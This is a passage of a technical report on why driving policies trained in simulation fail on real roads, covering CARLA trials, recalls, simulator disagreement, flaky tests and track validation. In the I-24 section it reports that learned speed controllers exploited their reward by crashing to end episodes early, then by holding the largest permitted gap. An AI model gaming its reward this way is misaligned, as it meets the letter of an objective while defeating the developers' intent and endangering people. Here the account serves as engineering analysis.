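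The policy trained with the least visual variety (one weather setting, simple graphics and no image noise) was the worst of the ten. Randomising the car's steering response, delays and target speed did not help. Both policies trained this way drove below standard, and the one with memory did slightly worse than the one without, although Chen and colleagues' theory suggests that memory should help. The team suspects that its randomisation ranges did not suit the real car or that the larger network overfitted. It had already set CARLA's steering delay and maximum steering angle to values measured on the car. Rizvi and Tomar found that adding randomisation after measurement made their pendulum policies worse, and something similar may have happened here.

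The team identified a cause for two failures. CARLA's first two towns have only double-line road markings, and policies trained there did not respond to single lines in real footage. The problem disappeared when the team added its own maps with single lines. Those maps also resembled the test area in other ways, so the single lines may not fully explain the improvement.

The other failure came from rewarding the policy for following straight lines between checkpoints. On one bend, the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed the kerb. On a bend with a radius of 15 m, for example, a line between checkpoints 20 m apart cuts almost 4 m inside the curve. The team noticed the mistake only when the real car also drove over the kerb. Because the policy behaved much the same in simulation and on the road, comparing its performance in the two would have shown no gap.

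### Overtaking with a simulator built from recordings

In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021), Wang, Amini and colleagues at MIT built a simulator from about an hour and a half of recorded driving instead of synthetic streets. It reprojects the recorded images and adds a computer-generated car for the policy to overtake. The team trained a steering policy in it by reinforcement learning and put the policy on a Lexus without further training. They report that this required no domain randomisation, although training did vary the other car's model and paint, and the brightness and contrast of the images.

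The safety driver intervened in three of 63 trials, each time while the policy was overtaking a moving car from the right. With 31 trials from the right and 32 from the left, all three interventions would fall on the right by chance about 11% of the time. The clearances are better evidence of a real difference. The smallest distance between the cars averaged 0.74 m when the policy overtook from the right and 1.41 m when it overtook from the left.

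Wang and colleagues suspect that the camera's angle had drifted since they calibrated it for the simulator. A drift of 1 degree shifts the apparent position of an object 5 m ahead by about 9 cm. This would add 9 cm of clearance on one side and remove as much on the other, a difference of 18 cm. The measured difference was 67 cm, which would require a drift of nearly 4 degrees. Unless the policy's steering amplified the error, the camera angle is probably not the whole explanation.

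The paper gives a different explanation for one intervention. The policy steered back into the lane too early, after the car it was overtaking had left the camera's view. According to the team, the test car was moving too slowly for the network to remember the other car. The team had recorded its data at about 30 km/h but ran the trials at about 15 km/h for safety, so this precaution may have contributed to the failure.

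In simulation, the same method needed an intervention in 13% of overtaking runs in a garage and 17% on rural roads, compared with 5% in the real trials. The simulator counted any overlap between the two cars as an intervention, while on the track a person decided when to take over, so the lower rate in the real trials does not show that the policy drove better in reality.

### A CARLA policy on an electric van

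The policies in *Sim2Real-AD* originally used inputs and outputs that existed only in CARLA. They received a perfect overhead map of their surroundings, with 14 layers for features such as roads, vehicles and traffic lights, and they controlled CARLA's steering and throttle directly. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison replaced these inputs and outputs so that a policy could drive a Ford E-Transit van without any training on real roads.

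#### New inputs and outputs

On the van, the map comes from one front camera. A ready-made network labels each pixel, and a geometric formula projects the labels onto the ground, which it assumes is flat. For a camera at height h, a point on the road that appears at an angle θ below the horizon lies at a distance

$$x = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

The van's camera is 1.7 m above the ground. If the van pitches by half a degree, a point 5 m ahead appears to move by 15 cm, and a point 15 m ahead appears to move by 1.3 m. The map therefore gets much less reliable with distance.

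The team compared this map with CARLA's perfect one in 200 simulated scenes. The area marked as road in both maps was 35% of the area marked as road in at least one. For lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, the figure was below 1%. Flat-ground projection works especially badly for traffic lights because a signal mounted higher than the camera appears above the horizon, so the line of sight to it never meets the ground. The labelling network was also trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images whose labels mark traffic lights but not their colour.

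On the output side, the policy now chooses a path curvature κ and a speed. A controller converts the curvature into a steering angle δ for the vehicle's wheelbase L:

$$\delta = \arctan(L\kappa)$$

The CARLA car has a wheelbase of 2.875 m and turns its wheels by 16 degrees to follow a curve with a radius of 10 m. The van has a wheelbase of 3.67 m and needs 20 degrees for the same curve. At 16 degrees, the van would follow a curve with a radius of almost 13 m and run wide. Adapting the controller and the camera formula to the van took about 30 minutes.

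Changing the inputs and outputs at the same time made training unstable. The team therefore trained each policy for about a million steps with the new outputs and the perfect map, then for another half a million with the map from a simulated camera.

#### Red lights in simulation

The team applied this process to three policies trained with different rewards. ChatScene-SAC has a hand-written reward. VLM-RL gets part of its reward from a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text. This model compares each scene with descriptions of a clear road and a collision. DriveVLM-RL adds a second model that assesses risk over several camera frames. Both models run only during training.

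With the camera-derived map, red-light violations ended 12 of 30 test episodes for ChatScene-SAC, 16 for VLM-RL and 13 for DriveVLM-RL. The other episodes ended in a collision or success. *Sim2Real-AD* attributes the violations to noisy perception, but gives no red-light counts for the earlier stages.

Its other results do allow an estimate. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in neither success nor a collision, and in the last column all of these were red-light violations.

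| Policy | Perfect map, CARLA controls | Perfect map, new controls | Camera map, new controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-SAC | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| VLM-RL | 50% | 40% | 53% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23% | 33% | 43% |

The shares in the first two columns are upper limits on red-light violations, because they may include other failures, such as getting stuck. If the team classified episodes the same way at each stage, violations therefore rose by at least 40, 13 and 10 percentage points when the camera map replaced the perfect one. With 30 episodes per policy, the two smaller increases could be due to chance, but the increase for ChatScene-SAC is too large for that. ChatScene-SAC also had fewer chances to meet a red light with the camera map, because it drove a shorter distance per episode (70 m, compared with 127 m).

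VLM-RL's reward may also be a problem. Even with the perfect map and the original controls, half of its episodes ended in neither success nor a collision. If many of those were red-light violations, its reward had not trained it to stop reliably, and better perception alone would not fix this.

#### Results on the van

The team tested DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL on quiet streets in Madison on December 23, 2025. Each policy had 20 attempts at each of three tasks, with the speed limited to 15 km/h.

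| Task | DriveVLM-RL successes | VLM-RL successes |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 | 14 |
| Getting around a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 15 | 2 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of DriveVLM-RL's attempts and 16 of VLM-RL's. The difference in car-following could be chance, but the other two differences are too large to be. *Sim2Real-AD* attributes the differences to DriveVLM-RL's richer reward, since everything else on the van was the same. But the team tested only one trained network of each type, so some of the difference could come from those particular networks rather than the reward.

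A safety layer also checked every command and could brake for a nearby obstacle, which makes it harder to tell how much the policy contributed to the driving. When the team replayed recorded images from the stop-sign task, DriveVLM-RL's requested speed fell only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h in frames showing a hazard. The replay was meant to check that the policy reacts, not to measure how well it drives, and real driving differs from replay. But a request for 30 km/h does not explain how the van stopped. The safety layer cannot fully explain the result either, because VLM-RL had the same layer and usually failed.

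None of the van's tasks involved a traffic light, so the most common failure in the simulated tests could not occur on the road. The simulated routes had dense traffic and signals, while the van attempted one simple task at a time, so its higher success rates do not show that the policy drove better on the road. The team describes the road tests as a proof of concept.

### A hundred cars on a Tennessee highway

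The largest of these trials aimed instead to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. In November 2022, a group of universities put learned speed controllers on 100 Nissan Rogues and drove them on Interstate 24 near Nashville. A human steered each car, and the policy adjusted the car's adaptive cruise control. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the controllers and the faults that appeared on the road.

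#### The simulator and its reward

In *From Sim to Real*, Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2024) explain how they built a simulator for a related four-car test on the same highway, where they recorded 772 km of driving. The simulator has a single lane. A lead car repeats a recorded drive, a car controlled by the policy follows it, and IDM cars follow behind. The 100-car project used the same arrangement.

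Two choices in this design affect how much the policy seems to help. The team set the IDM so that small disturbances grow into traffic waves at speeds below 18 m/s, as they do in real traffic. With a more stable setting, the waves would have died out by themselves and the policy would have had nothing to learn. The estimated fuel saving therefore depends partly on how well this setting matches real drivers. The single lane also matters because the policy smooths traffic by leaving a larger gap, which other drivers could move into on a multi-lane road. Lichtlé and colleagues discarded their data on the cars ahead of the recording car because they recognised that cutting in depends on the gap.

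The policies also exploited the reward during development. Jang and colleagues first penalised only fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash. If the penalty is 0.2 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99, driving on indefinitely adds up to −20 points, while a crash ends the episode with no further penalty. The next version added 1 point per step but also penalised gaps that were too small or too large, and the cars still crashed. The crashes stopped when the team included the fuel used by the 24 cars behind in the reward and made the policy plan further ahead. The policy then stayed as far behind the car in front as the rules allowed, until the team added a small penalty for the gap.

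In simulation, the final design improved fuel economy by 9.1% in one congested scenario where 4% of cars used it. It used one policy below 60 mph and another at higher speeds, because the low-speed policy cut average speed by 28% or more in free-flowing traffic.

#### What went wrong on the road

The team wanted the policy to run on nearly 100 ordinary cars, so they did not give it the distance to the car ahead. The policy relied on a central server for target speeds, and each car's own cruise control kept the car from hitting the one in front. The table lists the problems the team recorded each day.

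| Day | Cars | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 with standard cruise control, 5 testing the policy | Cruise control responded late; the server sent default speeds or nothing; cars misjudged their direction of travel; the speed setting went to 59 mph at a standstill |
| Tuesday | 8 testing the policy; bad weather kept the rest off the road | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 with the policy, 10 testing changes | Some eastbound locations counted as westbound; the server was offline for about ten minutes |
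| Thursday | More than 80 with the policy, 10 testing a fix | The server responded slowly or not at all |
| Friday | 100 with the policy | None listed |

Only the late response of the cruise control clearly involves simulated vehicle physics. Most of the other problems came from software around the policy. For example, the policy was supposed to operate only on the westbound side, and the first version of the direction check tested whether one GPS coordinate was increasing. When the car stood still in a traffic jam, GPS noise sometimes made the coordinate fall, so the check switched the policy off in the traffic it was meant to smooth.

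The team also made changes during test drives. Drivers found the speed changes uncomfortable, so the team limited each new setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent speed. The policy needed acceleration as an input, but the cars did not provide it, so the team estimated it from changes in speed.

#### Did the policy smooth the traffic?

Jang and colleagues could not measure the fuel saving directly, because nobody knows how the traffic would have moved without the policy. Traffic also varied too much for a simple comparison between days, and Tuesday, the day with the fewest equipped cars, had bad weather. They instead used roadside cameras to compare vehicles close behind an equipped car with vehicles farther back.

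Vehicles close behind an equipped car had less variable speeds. On Friday, in slower traffic, the covariance matrix of speed and acceleration had a determinant of 10.23 for vehicles within 300 m of an equipped car and 14.40 for those between 300 and 600 m. The determinant is proportional to the square of the area over which the values spread, so that area was about 16% smaller for the closer vehicles.

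The fuel result is harder to interpret because vehicles close behind an equipped car burned less fuel per second but also drove more slowly. A car that burns 1.0 ml of fuel per second at 10 m/s uses 100 ml per kilometre, while one that burns 1.1 ml per second at 12 m/s uses only about 92 ml. A lower rate per second therefore does not establish a saving over the whole trip. Equipped cars might also have been more common in certain lanes or at certain times, which would affect both comparisons. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that further analysis could change them.

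### Recalls and investigations

Companies that run commercial fleets rarely publish how they trained their driving policies. The public record consists mainly of recall notices, regulators' files and company statements.

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. NHTSA's opening document describes six reported crashes in which a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla had since taken action. Repeated failures in one place suggest a local cause, such as the position of the signals or a mistake in the map, but they could also come from a junction layout that was rare in training.

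In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals and left many Waymo cars standing at junctions. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that the power cut produced more requests than usual at once. By this account, the confirmation procedure caused the delay. A simulator that tests one car at a time would not reproduce it, because requests queue only when many cars send them together.

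Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall in 2025 over unexpected braking. Two motorcyclists had run into the backs of its test vehicles after the vehicles braked suddenly.

None of these accounts names training in simulation as the cause, so none is evidence of simulator bias.

### Why a recall does not identify the cause

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 shows how hard it is to trace a road incident to simulator bias. The company recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles because it could let them pass a stopped school bus whose red lights were flashing and whose stop arm was out. The recall establishes that the cars did this and that Waymo changed the software, but not why the software behaved that way. Simulation could have contributed, since Waymo trains partly on simulated rare events, but several other explanations also fit the behaviour.

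| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Simulated buses had no stop arm, or passing them carried no penalty | The policy detects the arm and still passes, and stops after retraining in a corrected simulator |
| Human drivers in the training recordings passed stopped buses | The policy passes in situations that resemble those recordings |
| The car did not detect the lights or the arm | The car's log contains no detection, or a late one |
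| The map or the rules were wrong | The car treats the road as divided, where many states let oncoming traffic continue |
| Remote staff gave a wrong instruction | The log contains an instruction to proceed |

More than one explanation may apply. In an Atlanta incident that prompted an NHTSA investigation, Waymo said that its car could not see the school bus's lights or stop arm from its position. This suggests an obstructed view, which does not explain every other case. Mistakes by remote staff could also be a cause, as Waymo attributed a red-light violation in San Francisco in January 2024 to a wrong instruction from a remote worker.

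A software update that makes the car wait for school buses would not show whether the simulator caused the original fault. A developer can add a rule that overrides the driving policy, and that rule would work equally well whether the fault lay in the simulator, the recordings or the reward.

To identify the cause, an investigator would need the car's log from the seconds before the incident, showing what the car detected, what the policy proposed, whether a safety layer changed that proposal and what remote staff sent. The investigator could then rerun the policy with the correct detections. If the policy now stops, perception was probably at fault. If it still passes the bus, the developer would have to disclose whether the training simulator included stop arms, how it scored passing one, and how much of the training used recorded driving.

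The strongest evidence that a simulator error caused an incident would come from retraining the policy with only the suspected error corrected, then running both versions on the same incident. Each version would need several training runs, because two runs with identical settings can produce policies that behave differently. Developers could do this privately and publish the result without releasing the policy or the simulator. In the kerb case, Osiński and colleagues could identify a likely cause without retraining because they had the reward, the simulated route and the real car's path, and the same mistake appeared in all three.

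## Tests run inside simulation before deployment

A developer who suspects that a policy depends on its simulator can test for this before putting the policy in a car. The developer can, for example, change one setting, hide an object, repeat a scenario in the same simulator, run it in a second one, or watch the failures one by one. A failure can reveal a dependence on the simulator, but a pass is weaker evidence because the test also runs in a simulator.

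### Sweeping the signal settings

A sweep changes one setting in small steps and holds everything else fixed. To test for dependence on simulated traffic signals, a developer could take these steps:

1. Freeze the policy, so that it cannot learn from the test.
2. Set up a simple approach to a junction at 50 km/h. Make the light turn yellow when the car is 20 m from the line, then 25 m, and so on up to 80 m.
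3. At each distance, vary the yellow interval in steps of 0.25 s from 3 to 6 s, the range that US guidance recommends.
4. Repeat every combination with several hundred random seeds, which change the surrounding traffic and the sensor noise.
5. Return the yellow to its training value and vary the rate of false colours over the range found in recordings from the car's own camera. Vary how long each false colour lasts as well.
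6. Plot red-light violations and unnecessary stops against each setting, and look for a sudden change near the value used in training.

The number of seeds determines how rare a problem the sweep can detect. If n runs produce no violations, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 runs without a violation put the rate below about 1%. Doing 300 runs for each combination of 13 distances and 13 yellow lengths takes about 50,000 runs. If each run covers 20 s of driving, a simulator as fast as PufferDrive could finish in about a minute, while one that runs in real time would need about 12 days.

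Suppose the policy trained with a 4 s yellow and, as in the earlier calculation, continues if it is within 55.6 m of the line when the light turns yellow. From 55 m away, it runs the red whenever the yellow is shorter than 3.96 s, so violations at that distance drop abruptly to zero almost exactly at the training value. From 50 m away, the drop is at 3.6 s. When a plot combines all distances from 20 to 80 m, violations fall steadily from 23% at a 3 s yellow to 12% at 3.5 s, then level off at zero from 4 s.

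The position of the bend helps identify the rule the policy follows. A policy that continued only when it was too close to stop comfortably, within 46 m, would have no violations at yellows longer than 3.3 s, whatever yellow length it had trained with. Counting unnecessary stops also matters, because otherwise a policy that brakes at every yellow, even from 20 m, could appear nearly perfect.

For false colours, the plot should instead show unnecessary stops per false red, to reveal whether the policy's response changes with the error rate. The total number of unnecessary stops will increase with the error rate even if the response stays the same, because more approaches will contain a false red. At ten frames a second, a five-second approach to a green light has a 5% chance of containing at least one false red if the error rate is 0.1% per frame, and a 92% chance if it is 5%.

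A flat plot shows only that the policy handles these signals on these approaches. The policy might still fail when a short yellow coincides with a downhill slope and slow brakes. Testing every combination of ten settings at 13 values each would take about 138 billion runs, so a developer has to choose which combinations to test and can miss one in which the policy fails.

### Changing or removing a cue

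A shortcut may depend on an object rather than a number, so a developer also needs to move or delete parts of the scene. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) did this with their planner at the University of Tübingen. The planner receives a list of nearby objects from CARLA instead of camera images, so the team could change the scene by editing the list. The planner learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that can solve every scenario in CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0.

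PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, compared with 97.0 for the expert. On a set of simpler routes averaging 1.5 km, it scored 74.7, slightly above the expert's 73. But on CARLA's long validation routes, it scored 28.6 against the expert's 61.6, and its score fell to 13.4 when it was trained without data from the validation town.

The altered scenes revealed faults that these scores do not identify.

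| Change to the scene | What the policy planned | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane or to the right of the car's lane | To steer around them as if they were still in its lane | Too few kinds of obstacle in CARLA |
| Cones removed, warning sign left in the lane | To drive on as if the lane were clear | Too few kinds of obstacle in CARLA |
| Car placed close to the roadworks | A lane change too gradual to miss them | The expert always changes lanes in much the same way |
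| Car turned by up to 30 degrees while oncoming traffic blocked the way | To drive at normal speed once the angle reached about 10 to 15 degrees | The expert turns out only when the road is clear |
| Car moved closer to a parked vehicle about to pull out | To slow down as the gap shrank, but to drive at 36 km/h once it was under 6 m | No late cut-ins in the training data |
| Speed limit raised near a crossing pedestrian | To stop closer to the pedestrian | The policy treats a higher limit as a higher speed of its own |

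In the rotation test, the policy relied on a shortcut. When a car in the training data was already at an angle to its lane beside an obstacle, the road ahead was clear, because the expert had waited until it was. The policy could therefore use its own angle to decide whether to go, and it ignored the oncoming traffic in the altered scenes. Training included slightly rotated and shifted starting positions, which reduced this effect but did not remove it.

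The parked-vehicle failure arises because CARLA uses the approaching car's speed to determine when the parked vehicle pulls out. The policy recognises the arrangement of parked cars and brakes before anything moves, which delays the event. The car then gets closer to the still-parked vehicle than the expert ever did, and the policy accelerates into that vehicle's path.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also found failures in unaltered scenes. The policy sometimes grazed obstacles, which they attribute to the expert's small safety margins. It often kept accelerating after a crash, because the training data contained only successful drives. On some rural roads it hit fences that were missing from its inputs.

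The evidence that the policy misreads these scenes is strong, but the evidence for the causes is weaker. The team inferred the causes from the training data and did not test them by retraining the policy on more varied driving. The rotation plot covers four scenarios, and the parked-vehicle plot starts from one. The team acknowledges that some failures may be specific to CARLA or to this expert.

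Cue tests can give ambiguous results. A policy that behaves correctly after a developer removes one suspicious cue may be relying on another that carries the same information. The correct action may also be the same with or without the cue. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed road users one at a time and measured the effect on both the Gigaflow policy and the network that estimates its future reward. A speeding car approaching a queue at a red light can lower the estimated reward without changing the action, because a driver in the queue may have no way to avoid it. The Tartu test with hidden stop lines was easier to interpret because the line should have determined who waited.

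To test whether a policy obeys traffic lights, a developer could turn the light red while the car ahead drives through it. If the policy follows that car through, it may have learned to copy other cars instead of obeying the signal. If the policy stops, the developer still needs to repeat the test with no car ahead and with the light partly hidden.

### The same scenario in two simulators

In the earlier comparisons, policies trained in one simulator were tested in another with new maps and traffic. Testers can make a narrower comparison by recreating one scenario as closely as possible in both simulators. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* with two commercial products, PreScan from Siemens and Pro-SiVIC from ESI Group.

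Researchers used two simulators to test PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. They kept the scene simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous situations. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, and the researchers then ran each set in the other simulator. A scenario counted as unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi failed to detect them.

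| Scenarios found in | Unsafe there | Also unsafe in the other simulator | Safe there | Unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 171 | 38 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 164 | 0 |

The simulators produced the same test result for 94% of the scenarios from Pro-SiVIC but only 53% of those from PreScan. Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close in 106, and PeVi detected the pedestrian in the other 45. Most of these disagreements therefore came from how the simulators moved the car and pedestrian, not from what PeVi detected.

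The search may have exaggerated the disagreement, because searching for failures in one simulator tends to find scenarios that depend on that simulator's quirks. But a more complex scene would give the simulators more ways to differ. The only consistent diagnosis was that PeVi failed at high speed. Every scenario with the car travelling at 72 km/h or more was unsafe in the simulator that produced it.

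*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports similar disagreement among three simulators used in research. The study tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. On one 70 m road with three bends, the car stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. The networks had trained on images from all three simulators, so unfamiliar graphics probably don't explain the difference.

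On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator also occurred in both of the others, in all five repeats. When the search used two simulators at once, 70% of the failures also occurred in the third. Some of this improvement comes from how the failures were counted, since those from the paired search had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more.

When two simulators disagree, it also matters which one shows the failure. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compares fast, simplified simulators with slower, more detailed ones. A failure that occurs only in the fast simulator is a false alarm that wastes effort, while one that occurs only in the detailed simulator is more serious because the fast one would miss it. If PreScan had been the fast simulator in Borg's study and Pro-SiVIC the detailed one, the PreScan tests would have produced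 151 false alarms and missed 38 failures.

One program learns from paired runs to predict where a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree, and uses the fast one only there. It found 2.1 times as many failures, on average, as testing only in the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. One of the two driving systems tested, Autoware Mini, also drives the University of Tartu's research car. The program treats the detailed simulator as correct, so it cannot detect that simulator's errors.

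Some evidence supports seeking agreement between simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two general-purpose simulators combined predicted a lane-keeping system's failures on a digital twin better than either did alone. A digital twin is itself a simulation, built to represent a particular physical system, so this result does not extend to the road. Two simulators can also agree because both have the same error.

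### The same scenario repeated

The tests above are hard to interpret if they are flaky, meaning that the same scenario can end differently when nothing has changed. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the driving system TransFuser++. They kept the system fixed and controlled its randomness so that any variation would come from the simulator.

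In 40 scenarios (31.3%), the number of violations of at least one type varied between runs. In one, the car met another at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it passed safely, hit the other car, got stuck, or got stuck and then caused several collisions. The team suspects that tiny differences in the cars' positions grew until they changed the outcome. In another scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but a software bug caused CARLA to record from zero to five collisions.

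The 31.3% figure includes scenarios that had, for example, two collisions in one run and three in the next, so it is not the share that changed from pass to fail. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower rate, 1 to 5% depending on the definition of failure. It excluded the flaky tests from its dataset, which makes the results more consistent but may remove borderline situations where a small error matters most.

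Collisions with vehicles were the least repeatable type of violation, with an average standard deviation of 0.30 in their number across the 40 flaky scenarios, compared with 0.03 for red-light violations. The low red-light figure is only partly reassuring for a signal sweep, because a system that almost never runs a red light will show little variation. Near the point in a sweep where results change abruptly, a few centimetres can decide whether the car crosses in time.

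Possible causes of differences between repeated runs include parallel tasks finishing in a different order, rounding in calculations, and code that depends on the computer's clock. Game engines, including the one CARLA runs on, also tend to be built for speed rather than exact repetition. The team used an old version of CARLA, and CARLA's developers claim that newer versions are more repeatable.

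Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios, each run at least ten times. That minimum takes 25 hours at five minutes a run. Ten runs are enough to show that a simulator is flaky, but they may not be enough to judge the car on one scenario, because a car that fails each run with probability p still passes all r independent runs with probability (1 − p)^r.

| Failure probability per run | Chance that ten runs all pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
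|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 2.8% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Some of the 88 scenarios that gave the same result ten times could therefore vary over more runs. Flakiness can also mislead a cue test, because a failure that disappears when a developer removes an object may have disappeared by chance. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses this problem for programs that reduce a failing test to the parts that cause the failure.

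A simulator can be perfectly repeatable and still be inaccurate. The same team ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, with a different driving policy, and all ten runs of each scenario were identical once they reset the simulator properly between scenarios. Any error in how MetaDrive modelled the brakes would have recurred in all 2,000 runs.

### Inspecting failures by hand

Simulator bugs become easier to find as a policy improves, because they cause a larger share of the remaining crashes. Suppose a bug causes one crash per million km. If the policy's own mistakes cause one every 10,000 km, the bug accounts for about 1% of crashes. If they cause one every 10 million km, the bug accounts for about 91%.

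Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained policies to a high standard in Gigaflow, then watched videos of the remaining collisions and departures from the road to separate coding errors and numerical inaccuracies from bad decisions. They fixed the errors they found and trained again. Each round improved both the training and the benchmark results.

To fix a rare bug, the team had to find the exact steps that reproduced it. They built tools to record and display what happened in the simulator. They also made a simplified version of the simulator with a single car, in which a policy finished training in under 20 minutes. By repeatedly retraining from scratch in simplified versions, they could quickly notice when a code change had broken something.

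Watching crashes reveals only the simulator bugs that cause recorded failures. Bugs that make driving too easy, such as failing to register a collision, leave no recorded crash. To find them, a developer would also have to review drives that scored well, especially those that scored better than expected. Reviewers who built the policy may be too quick to blame the simulator, so a second group could classify the same videos without knowing the first group's verdicts.

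Correcting known bugs and rerunning the same policies shows how much the bugs affected the scores. Chen, Ye and colleagues did this with Bench2Drive by disabling an invisible stop sign, keeping most vehicles from vanishing during a scenario and correcting where cyclists appeared. They also shortened the time limits. They ended each run at the first collision because a cyclist could otherwise keep moving and register several collisions from one crash.

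PlanT 2.0's score fell from 92.4 to 84.6 and the expert's from 97.0 to 94.6, while UniAD, a much weaker camera-based system, stayed at about 45.7. Chen, Ye and colleagues attribute the strong planners' lower scores mainly to the stricter handling of failures. But they also state that ending a run at a collision does not affect the success rate, which fell from 83.8% to 76.1% for PlanT 2.0.

Another change must explain that fall, unless the two teams ran the planner differently. The vanishing vehicles could explain it, since Gerstenecker and colleagues mention that a car in CARLA can wait after a crash until the scenario times out and the other vehicles disappear. The shorter time limits could also explain it. Applying the corrections one at a time would show which ones lowered PlanT 2.0's score.

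## Comparing simulation with track and road, and what regulators require

In a matched test, a developer drives a scenario on a track or road, rebuilds it in simulation, runs the same software there and compares the results. European and UN rules now require manufacturers to support simulated safety tests with evidence that the simulator is accurate. These requirements don't cover simulators used only for training.

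### How a matched test works

To check a simulated yellow light, a developer could drive a test car towards a signal on a track at 50 km/h and turn the light yellow when the car is 50 m from the line. Instruments record the positions of the car and everything around it, the time of the change and the driving software's commands. The developer then rebuilds the scene from these recordings rather than from the plan, since the light may have changed when the car was 48 m away, and runs the same version of the software in the simulated car. Both the track test and the simulation need several runs because their results vary.

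The developer compares the trajectories and the verdicts, which here depend on whether the car entered on red. If the real car stops 20 cm past the line and the simulated one stops 20 cm before it, the trajectories almost match, but only the simulated car passes the test. If the two cars start braking at different points and both stop well short of the line, the trajectories can differ by metres, but both cars pass.

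On a public road, the developer can't repeat the scenario and has to rebuild it from the car's log, so the problems with simulated traffic described earlier can affect the comparison.

### Why average agreement can mislead

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 scenarios both on the road and in simulation, with these invented results:

| | Safe on the road | Unsafe on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in simulation | 960 | 8 |
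| Unsafe in simulation | 20 | 12 |

The eight scenarios that were safe in simulation but unsafe on the road are the most harmful errors, because a developer who relied on the simulator would release the software without fixing those failures. The simulator's results were correct in 97.2% of scenarios, but it missed 40% of the real failures. A simulator that passed every scenario would have been correct in 98% of them without detecting any failures.

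Correlation can hide the same problem. Suppose the developer compares simulated and real values of the closest distance to another road user, which has a standard deviation of 7 m across scenarios. The simulated distance is typically within half a metre of the real one, but in the eight harmful scenarios the simulator shows 3 m of clearance and the real car hits something. The correlation is about 0.997, and it would round to the same figure if the simulator were as accurate in those eight scenarios as in the rest.

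A constant error also doesn't affect correlation. If a simulator adds exactly 1 m to every distance, the correlation between simulated and real distances is 1, even though a car that misses a cyclist by 1 m in simulation would hit the cyclist on the road.

### Simulated failures on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) selected tests that had passed or failed in simulation and repeated them at GoMentum Station, a test track in California. Their car ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from Baidu, and their simulator contained a detailed copy of the track. In the scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then continued. A test counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

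The team simulated 1,294 versions with different timings, and 2% of the versions were unsafe. They chose seven versions and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, with settings close to those of unsafe tests | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with settings far from those of unsafe tests | 5 | 0 |

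The simulated failures recurred in 62.5% of runs on the track, once as a collision. Among the tests that passed in simulation, one track run was unsafe. It was a near miss in which the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. Track results also varied widely, with the closest distance ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 m across five runs of one test.

The team traced the collision to Apollo's failure to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding and going first. In the last, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. A test can fail in simulation and on the track for different reasons, so seeing a failure in both does not prove that the simulator reproduced its cause.

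Fifteen runs are too few to measure how often a simulated pass is unsafe in reality. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.2% to 32%. This rate matters because simulated passes far outnumber simulated failures. If the track rates applied to all 1,294 tests, about 84% of the unsafe outcomes would come from tests that passed in simulation. That share is probably too high, because the team deliberately included risky passes, but it shows why a developer can't retest only the simulated failures on the track.

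Confirming a low rate of unsafe runs takes a lot of track time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 tests passed in simulation is unsafe on the track, a team would need about 3,000 track runs with no unsafe result. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs. At 25 runs a day, 3,000 runs would take 120 days.

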